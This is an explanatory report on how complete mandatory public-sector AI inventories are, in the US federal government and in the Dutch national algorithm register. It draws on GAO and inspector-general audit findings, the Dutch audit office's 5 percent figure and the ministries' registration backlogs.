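# Why mandatory public sector AI inventories go unfilled and what fixes that

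## What is a public sector AI inventory, and what counts as unfilled?

A public sector AI inventory is a list that a public body keeps, and usually publishes, of the AI systems or algorithms it uses. Americans call it an inventory, while the Dutch government and the cities that keep such lists call it an algorithm register. US federal agencies have had to draw up inventories since a presidential order of December 2020, and the Dutch government opened its national register in early 2022. Both have grown fast. Fifty-six US agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and the Dutch register held 1,000 algorithms by September 2025. But auditors and journalists in both countries keep finding gaps, and what counts as a gap needs careful definition.

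### What goes into an entry

The American inventories count use cases. A use case is one purpose for which an agency develops, buys or uses AI, so a single piece of software can have several entries. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the exercise, sets out the form in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). An ordinary entry has up to 23 fields. A clerk could fill in some of them, such as the name, the bureau and the stage of development. Others require someone who knows the system, such as those on what data went into training or testing the model and which demographic variables it takes as inputs.

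Agencies must answer nine more questions about deployed high-impact AI, the federal category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. These include whether the agency tested the system before deployment, whether it completed an impact assessment, and whether people affected can appeal.

Agencies report everyday tools in less detail. OMB lists 20 common uses, from drafting documents to unlocking a phone by face recognition, and an agency only has to certify on a form which of them it has. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* therefore offers two sets of files for 2025, one for individual and one for consolidated use cases. An agency without any AI makes a zero return by emailing OMB and posting a notice on its website.

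The Dutch register covers algorithms in general, whether or not they are self-learning. Government guidance sorts them into three categories. Category A is high-risk AI, which faces the strictest duties under the EU AI Act. Category B is "impactful" algorithms, which affect citizens or businesses but are not high-risk under EU law. Category C is algorithms that a public body publishes for other reasons. In one progress note, the Ministry of Economic Affairs (Ministerie van Economische Zaken) counted two of its own entries in category A, ten in B and nine in C. Each entry has fields for administrative details, the considerations behind the algorithm and any impact tests.

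### What the lists are for

The Dutch register came out of a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (the Dutch senate), the government later wrote that the findings went well beyond the use of data, to financial trouble and broken families. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Four days later, in *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s*, Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues (2021) asked the government to stop using nationality, ethnicity and birthplace in its risk models and to set up a register.

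The motion's sponsors argued that deleting the nationality field from a risk model does not remove the danger of discrimination, because an agency can build much the same profile from a postcode or even an IP address. Somebody therefore has to look at the whole model. The motion calls for a register that describes which algorithms the government uses, for what purpose and on which datasets, so that everyone can watch for discrimination.

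The American lists were at first meant more for management. Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020) required agencies to check each AI system they found against a set of principles and to plan to fix or retire those that fell short. They had to share their lists with other agencies within 60 days of finishing them and with the public within 120. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* still presents the list partly as a way to promote innovation and efficiency.

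Auditors are a third group of readers. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has compared the inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the federal requirements. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general pressed the agency to better classify its high-impact uses, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported.

These readers need different things from the same entry. A chief information officer looking for duplicate purchases can manage with a name and a vendor, but a parent who suspects discrimination needs the data fields. An entry without them is nearly useless to that parent, even though it counts toward the total.

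### How binding the duty is

In the United States, the duty has three layers. The first, Executive Order 13960, required an annual inventory. It excluded the Defense Department, agencies wholly within the intelligence community, and independent regulators. It also expressly created no right enforceable against the government in court.

Congress put the duty into statute two years later with the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, now a note under *Responsibility of Director* in the U.S. Code. The act obliges the director of OMB to require an inventory from the head of each agency, but the section that does so sets no penalty. The duty now covers independent regulators but still excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It runs for five years, starting 60 days after enactment, and so will end in about February 2028 unless Congress renews it.

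The third layer is the working instruction. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo known as M-25-21, requires agencies to inventory their AI at least once a year, send the result to OMB and post a public version. It makes each agency's Chief AI Officer responsible for maintaining the inventory. If the statute lapses, the order and the memo would remain, but they are easier to undo, because a president can revoke an order and OMB can replace a memo. OMB did this in April 2025, when it replaced a memo barely a year old with M-25-21.

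"Mandatory" has a looser meaning in the Netherlands, where no statute obliges public bodies in general to fill the national register. The political pressure to fill it comes from parliamentary motions, which ask ministers to act but do not legally bind them, and from the promises ministers made in reply. There is therefore some basis for calling the register either compulsory or non-binding. A large majority voted for a motion from the MP Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, which followed the Klaver motion. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reported that entering all new high-risk algorithms was now compulsory (*verplicht*) for the government. Around the same time, a member of the lower house tabled another motion, arguing that the register was not binding and that many algorithms were missing from it (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

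A later motion, by the MP Six Dijkstra, asked ministries for a timetable for their impactful algorithms. The motion, in the record of the Tweede Kamer, contrasts the government's ambition to fill the register by the end of 2025 with how little the register held at the time. The ministries then promised to register their high-risk AI systems by that date. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) contains both this promise and the state secretary for the interior's judgment that a statutory duty was "not (yet)" opportune.

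A US agency that omits a system it should have listed breaches a legal duty, though there is no penalty for doing so, while a Dutch ministry that does the same has, in most cases, broken a promise to parliament.

### Four ways to fall short

People who call an inventory "incomplete" can mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

The most basic failure is to have no list at all. An agency that uses AI but reports none belongs in the same category, because the effect is the same. A milder failure is a list that nobody can find. FedScoop noted that some inventories under the 2020 order had never been posted on the government's central web page.

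Missing systems are harder to spot, because the list looks respectable. Since 2022, for example, the Dutch benefits agency has used an algorithm called *Persoonlijk begeleiden* ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to pay back a lot of childcare benefit and offer them help in time. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. In May 2025 the national audit office reported serious flaws and worried that what parents told their helpers could end up with the agency's fraud investigators. In December 2026 the algorithm was still in use and still not in the register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which carried a wire report of an investigation by *de Volkskrant*. Although its purpose is benign, it is the kind of system, at the same agency, that prompted the call for a register.

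An inventory can also have empty fields. Field completeness is the share of required information that a body has filled in for the systems it lists. It can be poor even when the list is long. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported that when the Dutch government's auditors checked 37 entries, the impact-test field was blank in two thirds of them.

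Finally, a fully completed entry can still be out of date or wrong. FedScoop described the early US inventories as inconsistent, late and sometimes mistaken. US entries go out of date partly because OMB asks for one inventory a year and mostly just encourages updates in between. Wrong answers can do more damage than blanks. The nine risk questions apply only if the agency itself has determined that a use is high-impact, so if it wrongly marks a use as not high-impact, it skips all nine and the entry still looks complete.

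An inventory can improve on one of these measures and appear to get worse on another. For example, an agency that hurriedly adds a hundred entries with little detail has fewer missing systems but more empty fields.

### The missing denominator

Coverage is the number of systems listed in an inventory divided by the number that should be listed. The first number is public, but the second is generally unknown, and the body best placed to count those systems is the one whose inventory is being assessed.

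An inventory can grow without becoming more complete. GovExec put the rise in US use cases from 2024 to 2025 at 105 percent, starting from 1,757. FedScoop gives the final 2024 total as 2,133, which makes the rise 69 percent. Whichever base is used, the growth could come from agencies using more AI, reporting more of what they already used, or splitting their work into smaller use cases. Coverage rises if agencies are reporting more of their existing use, but it could well be falling if they are using more AI. The same doubt applies to the Dutch register's growth from 675 to 1,000 entries in roughly the first eight months of 2025.

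A short list doesn't prove much either. The Ministerie van Algemene Zaken, the Dutch prime minister's own ministry, has a single algorithm in the register. The ministry says it finished a stocktaking in 2024, assessed the impact of every algorithm it found, and concluded that one qualified. If that is true, its coverage is 100 percent, compared with 50 percent for a ministry that lists fifty algorithms and omits fifty that it should have listed. But outsiders have no evidence beyond the ministry's own account. John Davisson, an attorney at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, made a similar complaint to FedScoop about the American inventories. He said agencies interpret the exemptions themselves and the public can't test what they withhold as easily as it can under freedom of information law, so "we really can't trust that these inventories include everything they're supposed to."

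A journalist who finds one unlisted algorithm has shown only that the inventory's coverage is below 100 percent. To measure coverage, someone independent would have to count the systems, at least in a random sample of offices, and compare the count with the inventory.

### Five conditions for a system to appear

Even without knowing how many systems should be listed, it is possible to work out where they go missing. Five things have to go right for a system to appear properly in a public list.

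An AI system appears in a public inventory only if several conditions are met. The inventory rule has to cover the system, so AI in US national security systems, for example, is left out. The agency has to know that it has the system, and off-the-shelf software may contain AI features that the buyer never asked for. Staff then have to decide that the system is in scope, though OMB tells agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when unsure. Publication has to be allowed, and US agencies may leave an entry out of the public version where disclosure law permits, but not to avoid embarrassment. Finally, someone has to write the entry and keep it current, which takes more work than it sounds. The Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) has had a project group working on this since 2023, in five phases that run from getting the subject onto the agenda to making registration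 routine. The group also helps staff write descriptions that citizens can understand.

A system has to pass every step, so modest losses at each one compound. The example below uses a hypothetical government with 100 AI systems. The shares are invented, and each applies to the systems that passed the previous step.

| Condition | Share that passes | Systems left |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers the system | 0.9 | 90 |
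| The agency knows it has it | 0.8 | 72 |
| Staff class it as in scope | 0.7 | about 50 |
| Publication is allowed | 0.9 | about 45 |
| Someone writes and updates the entry | 0.6 | about 27 |

No single step loses more than 40 percent, and yet only about 27 of the 100 systems end up in public view.

The coverage rate depends on which systems the inventory should have included. A citizen who wants to know about all government AI would count 27 of 100 systems, or 27 percent. An official would exclude the ten systems the rule never covered, which makes it 27 of 90, or 30 percent. If the agency also acted lawfully in withholding the five or so systems lost at the fourth step, excluding those too raises coverage to about 32 percent.

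The arithmetic also roughly shows where effort would help most. In this example, ending all withholding would raise the public total from 27 to 30, while halving the loss at the last step, where someone has to write the entry, would raise it to 36.

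## How complete are the US federal inventories?

The first outsiders to examine the federal inventories mostly checked whether they existed. For *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), the Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched public sources to see whether agencies had carried out two executive orders and a statute on AI. About half of the agencies they examined had published no inventory, even though some of these demonstrably used machine learning. The researchers could not tell whether these agencies had failed to start an inventory or had completed one without publishing it.

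Government auditors can also see the unpublished lists. They have mostly checked whether the fields in each entry are filled in, because they can measure that from the filings alone. They have looked for missing systems at only a few agencies, and found some each time.

### The 2023 audit of 23 agencies

The broadest audit so far is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023). GAO checked each entry in the lists that large civilian agencies sent to OMB for fiscal year 2022 against the instructions the agencies had received. Those instructions came from a council of federal chief information officers, which asked for much less than OMB does now: what the use case was, whom to contact, a summary, the stage of development, and whether the public could see the entry. GAO also ran electronic tests for obvious errors and reviewed written answers from officials who knew the data.

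Twenty of the 23 agencies reported a total of 1,241 use cases, and the other three reported none. Five of the 20 supplied everything required for every entry. The other 15 had gaps or errors, which the table below breaks down. An entry could have more than one problem, so the figures in the table can't be added up.

| Problem | Agencies | Entries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Required information missing | 13 | 346 of all entries gave no stage of development |
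| Stage of development not one of the permitted answers | 9 | 151 |
| Research projects that the rules excluded | 9 | 277 |
| Entries the agency later decided were not AI | 2 | 15 at the State Department alone |
| Duplicates | 4 | 8 with matching names and summaries |

No agency with more than six entries filled in the short inventory form correctly for all of them. The five complete inventories came from the Education Department (one entry), the Office of Personnel Management (three), the Justice Department (four), the Social Security Administration (five) and the National Science Foundation (six). Together they contain 19 of the 1,241 use cases, or 1.5 percent.

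A complete form is weak evidence that an agency has listed all its AI. The Justice Department passed GAO's test with four entries for 2022 and reported 314 for 2025. Part of that growth is new AI, but probably not all of it, and GAO's method would not have caught anything the department left out in 2022.

The total of 1,241 was also too high in one respect, because more than a fifth of the entries were research projects that agencies should have left off. Only 228 entries described AI that an agency said it was using, while 516 described plans. "1,200 uses of AI" is therefore a poor measure of how much AI the government used in 2022, since the entries were mostly plans, research projects and items with no recorded status.

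The public saw fewer use cases than OMB did. Agencies cleared 888 for release, and the Department of Energy cleared none of its 117. GAO counted a use case as undisclosed if the agency had marked it that way or had not answered the question, so some of these may reflect a skipped question rather than a decision to withhold.

The agencies' explanations were mundane. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development because none of the permitted answers fitted and the form had no "other" option. The US Agency for International Development blamed its research entries on a staff oversight. State Department officials had included research projects that they expected to go into use later. Some agencies had read the instructions differently from GAO. These reasons are believable, but they explain mistakes in the entries that agencies filed, and GAO was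 not asking why a system might have no entry at all.

The agencies' own checks were also weak. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was one of the two agencies that had listed items they later decided were not AI. A narrower GAO audit two months later, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reported that DHS did not verify whether the cases in its public inventory were correctly characterized.

### What became of the recommendations

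GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. In 15 of them, it called on an agency to add the missing information to its inventory and make the data follow the instructions. The rest covered matters such as government-wide guidance, staffing and plans for regulating AI.

By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The four concerned a public roadmap for OMB's policy guidance, two pieces of work on rotating federal staff between agencies, and a Transportation Department plan on its regulatory powers, so none was about fixing an inventory.

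GAO's status notes on each recommendation, most from mid-2024, show agencies trying to meet the recommendations but falling short. DHS and VA each sent GAO their 2023 inventories as proof of progress, and GAO found that both still had gaps. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not provide it. The Department of Transportation sent one that followed the previous year's instructions.

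That last case suggests that gaps can result from changing instructions rather than neglect. The government issued new reporting instructions in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so the requirements kept changing while agencies were correcting their 2022 inventories. The Treasury told GAO in June 2024 that it would make its inventory comply once OMB issued its final guidance. Waiting was reasonable, but it meant that a gap could stay open for another year even if no one had refused to close it.

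The count of four is probably out of date. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that GAO reviewed DHS's January 2026 inventory in February and found the required information in it. If so, DHS took a little over two years to do what GAO had asked. In September 2025, GAO told a congressional subcommittee that VA had still not carried out the recommendation to update its inventory.

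### The 2025 inventory and its two sets of totals

Agencies had to publish their 2025 inventories starting January 28, 2026. The original deadline was December 2, but the administration moved it because of the 43-day government shutdown. OMB put the combined list online in April. It has 3,611 use cases but leaves out some agencies, including the Defense Department. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on military AI, reports that the department had 378 use cases in February 2026.

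As in 2022, many entries describe AI that agencies are not yet using or have abandoned. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that about 9 percent of uses had been retired. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60 percent of entries with a listed stage were pilots or not yet deployed. That leaves perhaps a third in regular operation.

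FedScoop and Brookings report that the inventory grew by about 70 percent, while GovExec reports 105 percent. The 70 percent figure is better because it compares two finished inventories. GovExec's figure appears to use an early count of the 2024 inventory, made before all the agencies' lists were in.

The number of agencies also varies, from 41 in Brookings to 56 in GovExec, perhaps because they counted different things. Brookings counted agencies that "documented" individual use cases, while GovExec counted "submitting agencies." An agency can submit a zero return, or a form that covers only everyday tools such as chatbots, without listing any use cases of its own. If 15 agencies did that, both figures are right. GovExec may instead have counted some parts of departments as separate agencies. Whether an agency submitted anything matters for coverage, because even a zero return is a statement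 that an auditor can test.

More agencies now report AI use cases. Brookings counted 21 agencies in the 2023 inventory. The 2025 inventory had 41, nine of which were reporting for the first time.

### NASA's 425 entries

NASA reported 18 AI use cases for 2024 and 425 for 2025, when only the Department of Health and Human Services listed more. NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that neither the agency's AI strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. After changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 list, NASA had included research and development projects that it had previously left out.

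Earlier figures support that account. NASA had 390 entries in the 2022 inventories that GAO audited, more than any other agency. It then reported 33 for 2023 and 18 for 2024, according to a GAO data table. The 2025 figure is therefore close to the 2022 one. GAO had named NASA among the nine agencies that wrongly included research in 2022. The 2024 instructions then clarified the definition of research, and officials at NASA and the Department of Energy said this was why their totals fell that year. Changes in what NASA reported seem to account for most of the 95 percent drop in its count and most of the more than twentyfold rise that followed.

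The research exemption is hard to apply because it depends on the purpose of the work. Agencies can generally leave out basic and applied research, but must report work that aims to create an application for their own use. At a research agency, a project can become reportable without anyone noticing. The Department of Energy's inventory grew in 2023, shrank in 2024 and then rose by 330 percent to 340 entries in 2025.

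NASA's change accounted for 407 of the government-wide increase of nearly 1,500 entries. Without NASA, the total would still have risen by about 50 percent. NASA's additional entries also made science the most common category of federal AI in 2025.

The same effect distorts the longer trend. Brookings put the 2025 total at five times that of 2023, which implies about 720 use cases in 2023. GAO counted 1,241 for 2022, of which 888 were public. Federal agencies are very unlikely to have cut back on AI in the year after ChatGPT came out. NASA alone removed more than 350 entries between those two years, which is enough to explain the fall in the public total.

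But some of the growth reflects greater use of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a July report on generative AI, found that the use cases in 11 agencies' inventories nearly doubled from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that those involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Generative tools made up almost half of the increase. Most of them were new to government offices, so better reporting of old systems can't explain much of that part. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who carried out the Brookings analysis, whether the 2025 increase came from better reporting or more AI, she said it was "probably both and also NASA."

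### Missing risk information

Agencies marked 445 of the 3,611 use cases as high-impact, and these entries matter most to people outside government. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact use cases already deployed lacked some of the extra risk information OMB requires for them.

A use case counts toward that 85 percent if even one answer is blank, so the figure does not mean that most of the answers are missing. A blank may mean that the agency skipped a safeguard, such as testing, or that it used the safeguard but did not record it, and the public cannot tell which from the inventory. For six out of seven of these systems, then, the inventory lacks some of the information OMB requires about how the agency controls the risks.

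VA accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, but its paperwork alone almost certainly doesn't produce the whole result. If VA has the same share of the deployed high-impact uses, then even if every one of its entries has a gap, at least 70 percent of the other agencies' deployed high-impact uses would also need to have one for the overall figure to reach 85 percent.

VA's entries seem to have become less informative. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that VA had described in 2024 how it managed risks and protected veterans, and that the 2025 release had less detail. Friedler thought VA might still be taking the same care without publishing it, but said the missing detail left "a lot less confidence" that it was.

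The figures also date from around a deadline in early April 2026, when agencies had to bring certain high-impact uses into line with minimum safeguards or stop using them. Several agencies changed their inventories around then. Some added detail, which was the purpose of the deadline. Others removed the high-impact label from a use, so the extra questions no longer applied and blank answers no longer counted as gaps. Either change would improve the percentage. Agencies had already decided that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not.

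An agency can complete every field and still tell readers little. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, uses an app called Mobile Fortify that sends face images, fingerprints and photos of identity documents to be matched against government systems. In a June 2026 update, DHS listed the app as deployed and high-impact. According to EconoTimes, the answer to the question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights was "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gave no monitoring results or error rate, but an auditor checking for required information would count the field as complete. In October 2026, Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford argued in *Just Security* that the 2025 DHS inventory and its updates still did not give the public enough detail to judge the risks of particular systems.

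Ordinary fields also have gaps. Brookings found that most 2025 entries did not say how the agency had developed the system, so readers can't tell whether a contractor built it. Agencies also left the category blank for a significant share of uses. Some did not keep the permanent identification numbers that let readers follow a system from year to year, so Brookings matched entries by agency and name. It linked just over 1,000 of the roughly 2,130 use cases from 2024 to a 2025 entry. The others may have ended, changed names or been dropped by mistake, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

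### Systems that agencies left out

To find missing systems, an auditor needs something to compare the inventory with. The DHS inspector general had the department's internal list, which contained 66 use cases that DHS had left out of its public reporting without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes. For comparison, the department's entire public inventory for 2025 had 238 entries when it came out, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

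The department knew about those 66 systems, so the failure was in deciding what to publish. The inspector general also found 13 other entries that DHS had documented at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. In a passage of the audit quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*, the inspector general blamed the lack of a formal process to identify, review and validate what went into the inventory.

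Since then, DHS has continued to add some entries late and remove others. In July 2026 a critic complained to FedScoop that a high-impact tool used in immigration interviews had been running for a year before it appeared in the public inventory. DHS also deleted the entry for AskTSA, an assistant that helps airport security staff sort questions from the public, without giving a reason, so readers can't tell whether the department has stopped using it. OMB's rules call for agencies to keep reporting a use for a year after they end it, and DHS marked four other uses as retired.

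Even the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) internal inventory had gaps. It grew from 10 use cases in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, of which 65 were not public because they were sensitive or exempt research. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials told GAO about several AI tools the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases, none of which was in the inventory. More than a quarter of the inventory's entries did not explain how the AI was meant to benefit the agency.

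GAO's recommendations suggest why the tools were left out. GAO told the IRS to make clear to staff that the inventory should include contracted AI and sensitive law enforcement AI, with limited exceptions, and to search its existing contracts for unlisted AI. The IRS agreed. The case also shows a limit of the DHS method, since comparing a public list with an internal one can't reveal a system missing from both.

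Some omissions are visible without an audit. Brookings notes that the inventories omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort the Trump administration launched in early 2025. Its staff worked across many agencies, so it is unclear which agency should have listed their tools.

None of these findings gives a coverage rate for the whole government. GAO studied the IRS because Congress asked it to, and inspectors general audit their own departments, so the agencies are not a random sample. They may be worse than average, or just better examined. The counts of missing systems are also minimums, because the auditors found only the systems they could trace through an internal list, a contract or a helpful official. The cases do show that an audit of filed entries can miss a large failure, and the clearest example is the Small Business Administration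 (SBA).

The SBA was one of the three agencies that reported no AI in GAO's 2023 audit. But it was using a machine learning system, adopted in 2021, to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs, and should have disclosed it publicly. SBA officials later explained to GAO that they had looked for AI only within the office of the chief information officer, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026.

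In 2024 the SBA collected AI use cases through a central form that any office could submit, and found 21 at various stages. The agency said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December 2024, but it never did. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether the agency had sent the list to OMB, because the people responsible had left without documenting their decisions.

The SBA then paused all its AI projects in March 2025 and published its first inventory a year later, about six weeks after the deadline. It had seven entries, all at an early stage. The agency says it had stopped, paused or never deployed everything on the 2024 list, so the pause, rather than another failure to search, would account for most of the drop.

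Even so, in September 2026 the SBA's inspector general drew attention to a pilot project missing from the inventory. The pilot is meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans, much like the system the agency had failed to report in 2021. FedScoop linked it to a $300,000 contract that the SBA signed with the software company Palantir in January 2026. The inventory covered 2025, which partly excuses the omission, but the agency published it two months after signing the contract and could have added the project at any time since. Managers also told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, although it could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to set up a process for collecting use cases from the whole agency.

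GAO had missed all of this in its 2023 audit. It recorded that the SBA reported zero use cases, and it addressed none of its 35 recommendations to the agency. The Department of Housing and Urban Development also reported zero that year, and readers can't tell from the audit whether that was true.

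## How complete is the Dutch algorithm register?

The Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked government bodies which AI systems they had, then looked for those systems in the public register. It found 22 of 433, or 5 percent, as reported in *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024). GAO's 2023 audit, by contrast, started from what agencies had filed. The Dutch figure comes closer to a government-wide coverage rate than any from the American audits, but it is easy to misread.

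### How the audit office counted

The audit office surveyed 70 central government organizations, including the ministries, the police and the UWV, which pays unemployment benefits. It chose them for their effect on citizens and businesses, and all of them replied. Three ministries shared one form, so the results refer to 69 organizations. Each had to list the AI systems it was using and any it had experimented with in the previous five years. For each system, it gave a short description, the status, the results and the risk class it expected under the EU AI Act.

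The survey used the AI Act's definition, under which an AI system infers from its input how to produce its output. It therefore left out algorithms that only follow rules written by people, such as a program that calculates a benefit, although these can be listed in the register. It also left out military and national security systems, and any AI that civil servants used on their own initiative.

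Of the 433 systems, 120 were in use, 167 were ongoing experiments, 141 had ended, and the status of five was unknown. They ranged from antivirus software to fraud detection. The police had the most in use, with 23, followed by the UWV with ten. Nearly nine in ten organizations had three or fewer.

The audit office did not check the lists, so any system that an organization forgot or didn't recognize as AI is missing from the 433 and probably from the register too. The figure is therefore too low as a count of the government's AI, but too high as a count of what the register should have held. It includes abandoned experiments and office software, and the audit office pointed out that not every AI system has to be in the register.

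### Five percent of what?

Members of parliament have quoted the figure both as 5 percent of all AI systems and as 5 percent of high-risk ones. The first is correct, because the 22 registered systems are a share of all the systems the organizations reported, whatever their risk. The organizations rated only 30 of their current systems as high-risk, and 5 percent of 30 would be one or two systems. The registration figure doesn't separate the risk classes, so it can't show how many of those 30 were in the register.

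The percentage of systems registered depends a good deal on the denominator. The table compares the 22 registered systems with narrower groups from the same survey. The last three percentages are upper limits because each assumes that all 22 belonged to the group.

| Group of AI systems | Number | Share in the register |
|---|---|---|
| All reported | 433 | 5 percent |
| In use or under test | 287 | 8 percent at most |
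| Directly affecting citizens or businesses | 140 | 16 percent at most |
| In use | 120 | 18 percent at most |

So even on the most generous assumption, more than four in five of the AI systems in use were missing from the register in 2024. The register may have covered a larger share of the systems in use that directly affected people, which citizens would care about most, but that share would have to be much larger for the register to be called complete.

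### From 675 entries to 1,450

The register has grown quickly since then. It held 675 entries in January 2025. The monthly counts on the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) give 1,034 for July and 1,110 for September. By December it had 1,306, almost twice as many as in January, and on June 5, 2026 it had 1,450.

Public bodies added a net 53 entries to the register in October 2025, 62 in November and 81 in December. The monthly increase then dropped to 34 in January and was down to 20 by May. The ministries had a deadline at the end of 2025, and the likeliest explanation is that some of them were clearing a backlog of systems they already had. If so, at least part of the growth in late 2025 was a real gain in coverage rather than new use of AI.

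However, the total covers far more than the ministries. By June 2026, 513 organizations had joined the register, many of them municipalities, with an average of fewer than three entries each. Joining doesn't oblige an organization to publish anything. Maastricht, for example, had joined but had no entries.

### A promise that got narrower

In July 2023 the government told parliament in a letter that the register would be up to date in 2025, by which it meant that at least the high-risk algorithms would be in it. The audit office understood the policy more broadly, writing in its 2024 survey that national policy also required all impactful AI systems to be in the register by the end of 2025.

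*Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024), a summary by the Dutch open-government campaign group Open State, called the promise of a complete register in 2025 unachievable. It estimated that after two years public bodies had published only 2 percent of their impactful algorithms. If all of the roughly 675 entries at the time were impactful, that implies a total of more than 30,000 impactful algorithms. That total is very large and nobody has counted it, so the 2 percent is much less certain than the audit office's 5 percent. It was still reasonable to predict that a register meant to hold every impactful algorithm would not be complete in 2025.

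By 2025 the ministries were holding themselves to the narrower target of registering all their existing high-risk AI by the end of the year and adding any new high-risk system straight away. For impactful algorithms, they only had to give parliament a plan. At the end of 2024 they still had 312 impactful algorithms to register, but only 15 high-risk systems.

The ministries could also influence the size of the high-risk group, because they classified the systems themselves. The audit office warned in 2024 that organizations had an incentive to rate their systems below high-risk, since they would then face far fewer requirements under the AI Act. The organizations did not know the risk class of 42 of the 287 systems they were using or testing.

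The plans arrived in the summer of 2025. The table draws on letters from the ministries of justice (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, which also wrote for the asylum ministry), finance (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025), education (Ministerie van OCW, 2025), health (Ministerie van VWS) and economic affairs (Ministerie van EZ).

| Ministry | High-risk AI | Impactful algorithms | Plan for impactful algorithms |
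|---|---|---|---|
| Justice and asylum | 3 published, 7 to go | 11 published, 11 to go | All by the end of 2025 |
| Finance | None found | 166 found | Most in 2025, the benefits agency's in 2026 |
| Education | None found | Five entries of any kind | Stocktaking done by the end of 2025 |
| Health | Finished | Stocktaking not finished | At least one per organization in 2025, the rest in 2026 |
| Economic affairs | All by the end of 2025 | Stocktaking not finished | At least one in 2025, register updated by March 2026 |

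The climate ministry had no entries at all.

The ministries were at very different stages. Justice had finished its stocktaking and could say how many algorithms it had, while education was still working out what it had. The health and economic affairs ministries set themselves a target of "at least one" impactful algorithm for 2025. That is a good way to get every organization started, but meeting the target shows almost nothing about coverage, because an organization with 20 algorithms could do so by publishing one.

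Finance had by far the longest list, and its letter shows why the totals are hard to settle. The ministry, including the tax authority, reported no high-risk AI. The tax authority had counted 84 impactful algorithms and dealt with 39, which resulted in only 35 entries, partly because it had grouped some together. It expected the final number to change, since some algorithms would never go into operation. Customs had found 48 and published them all.

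### Did the ministries keep it?

On paper, every Dutch ministry has registered all its high-risk AI. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025* (May 2026), the government's annual report on its own operations, states that the ministries added eight high-risk systems during 2025 and had none left to add.

But they had begun the year with 15 on the list. Eight registrations can't clear a backlog of 15, so some systems must have left the list another way. The same happened with impactful algorithms, on a larger scale. The last column of the table below shows the minimum number of systems that left each list without being registered in that category, assuming every registration in 2025 came from the backlog.

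| Ministry and category | To register, end of 2024 | Registered in 2025 | To register, end of 2025 | Dropped off, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education, high-risk | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Justice and asylum, high-risk | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Education, impactful | 100 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Justice and asylum, impactful | 15 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Social affairs, impactful | 18 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

At least eight of the 15 high-risk systems and at least 110 of the 312 impactful algorithms disappeared from the backlog in this way. That is more impactful algorithms than the 90 the ministries still listed as outstanding at the end of 2025.

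This could have happened for innocent reasons. A ministry may have stopped using a system, merged it with another or decided on closer inspection that it belonged in a lower category. According to the annual report, totals shift because stocktaking is ongoing. The Ministry of Education gives another possible explanation in its letter, which mentions that some independent agencies in its field had reported using or developing high-risk AI or impactful algorithms and had to register these themselves. If the ministry had at first counted the agencies' systems as its own, removing them would have corrected its list without adding any systems to the register.

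The Justice Ministry's figures are harder to reconcile. In July 2025 the ministry planned to publish another 11 impactful algorithms by the end of the year. The annual report shows only four published in all of 2025, yet lists none as outstanding. The difference may be partly because the ministry's letter counted police entries, which the annual report leaves out.

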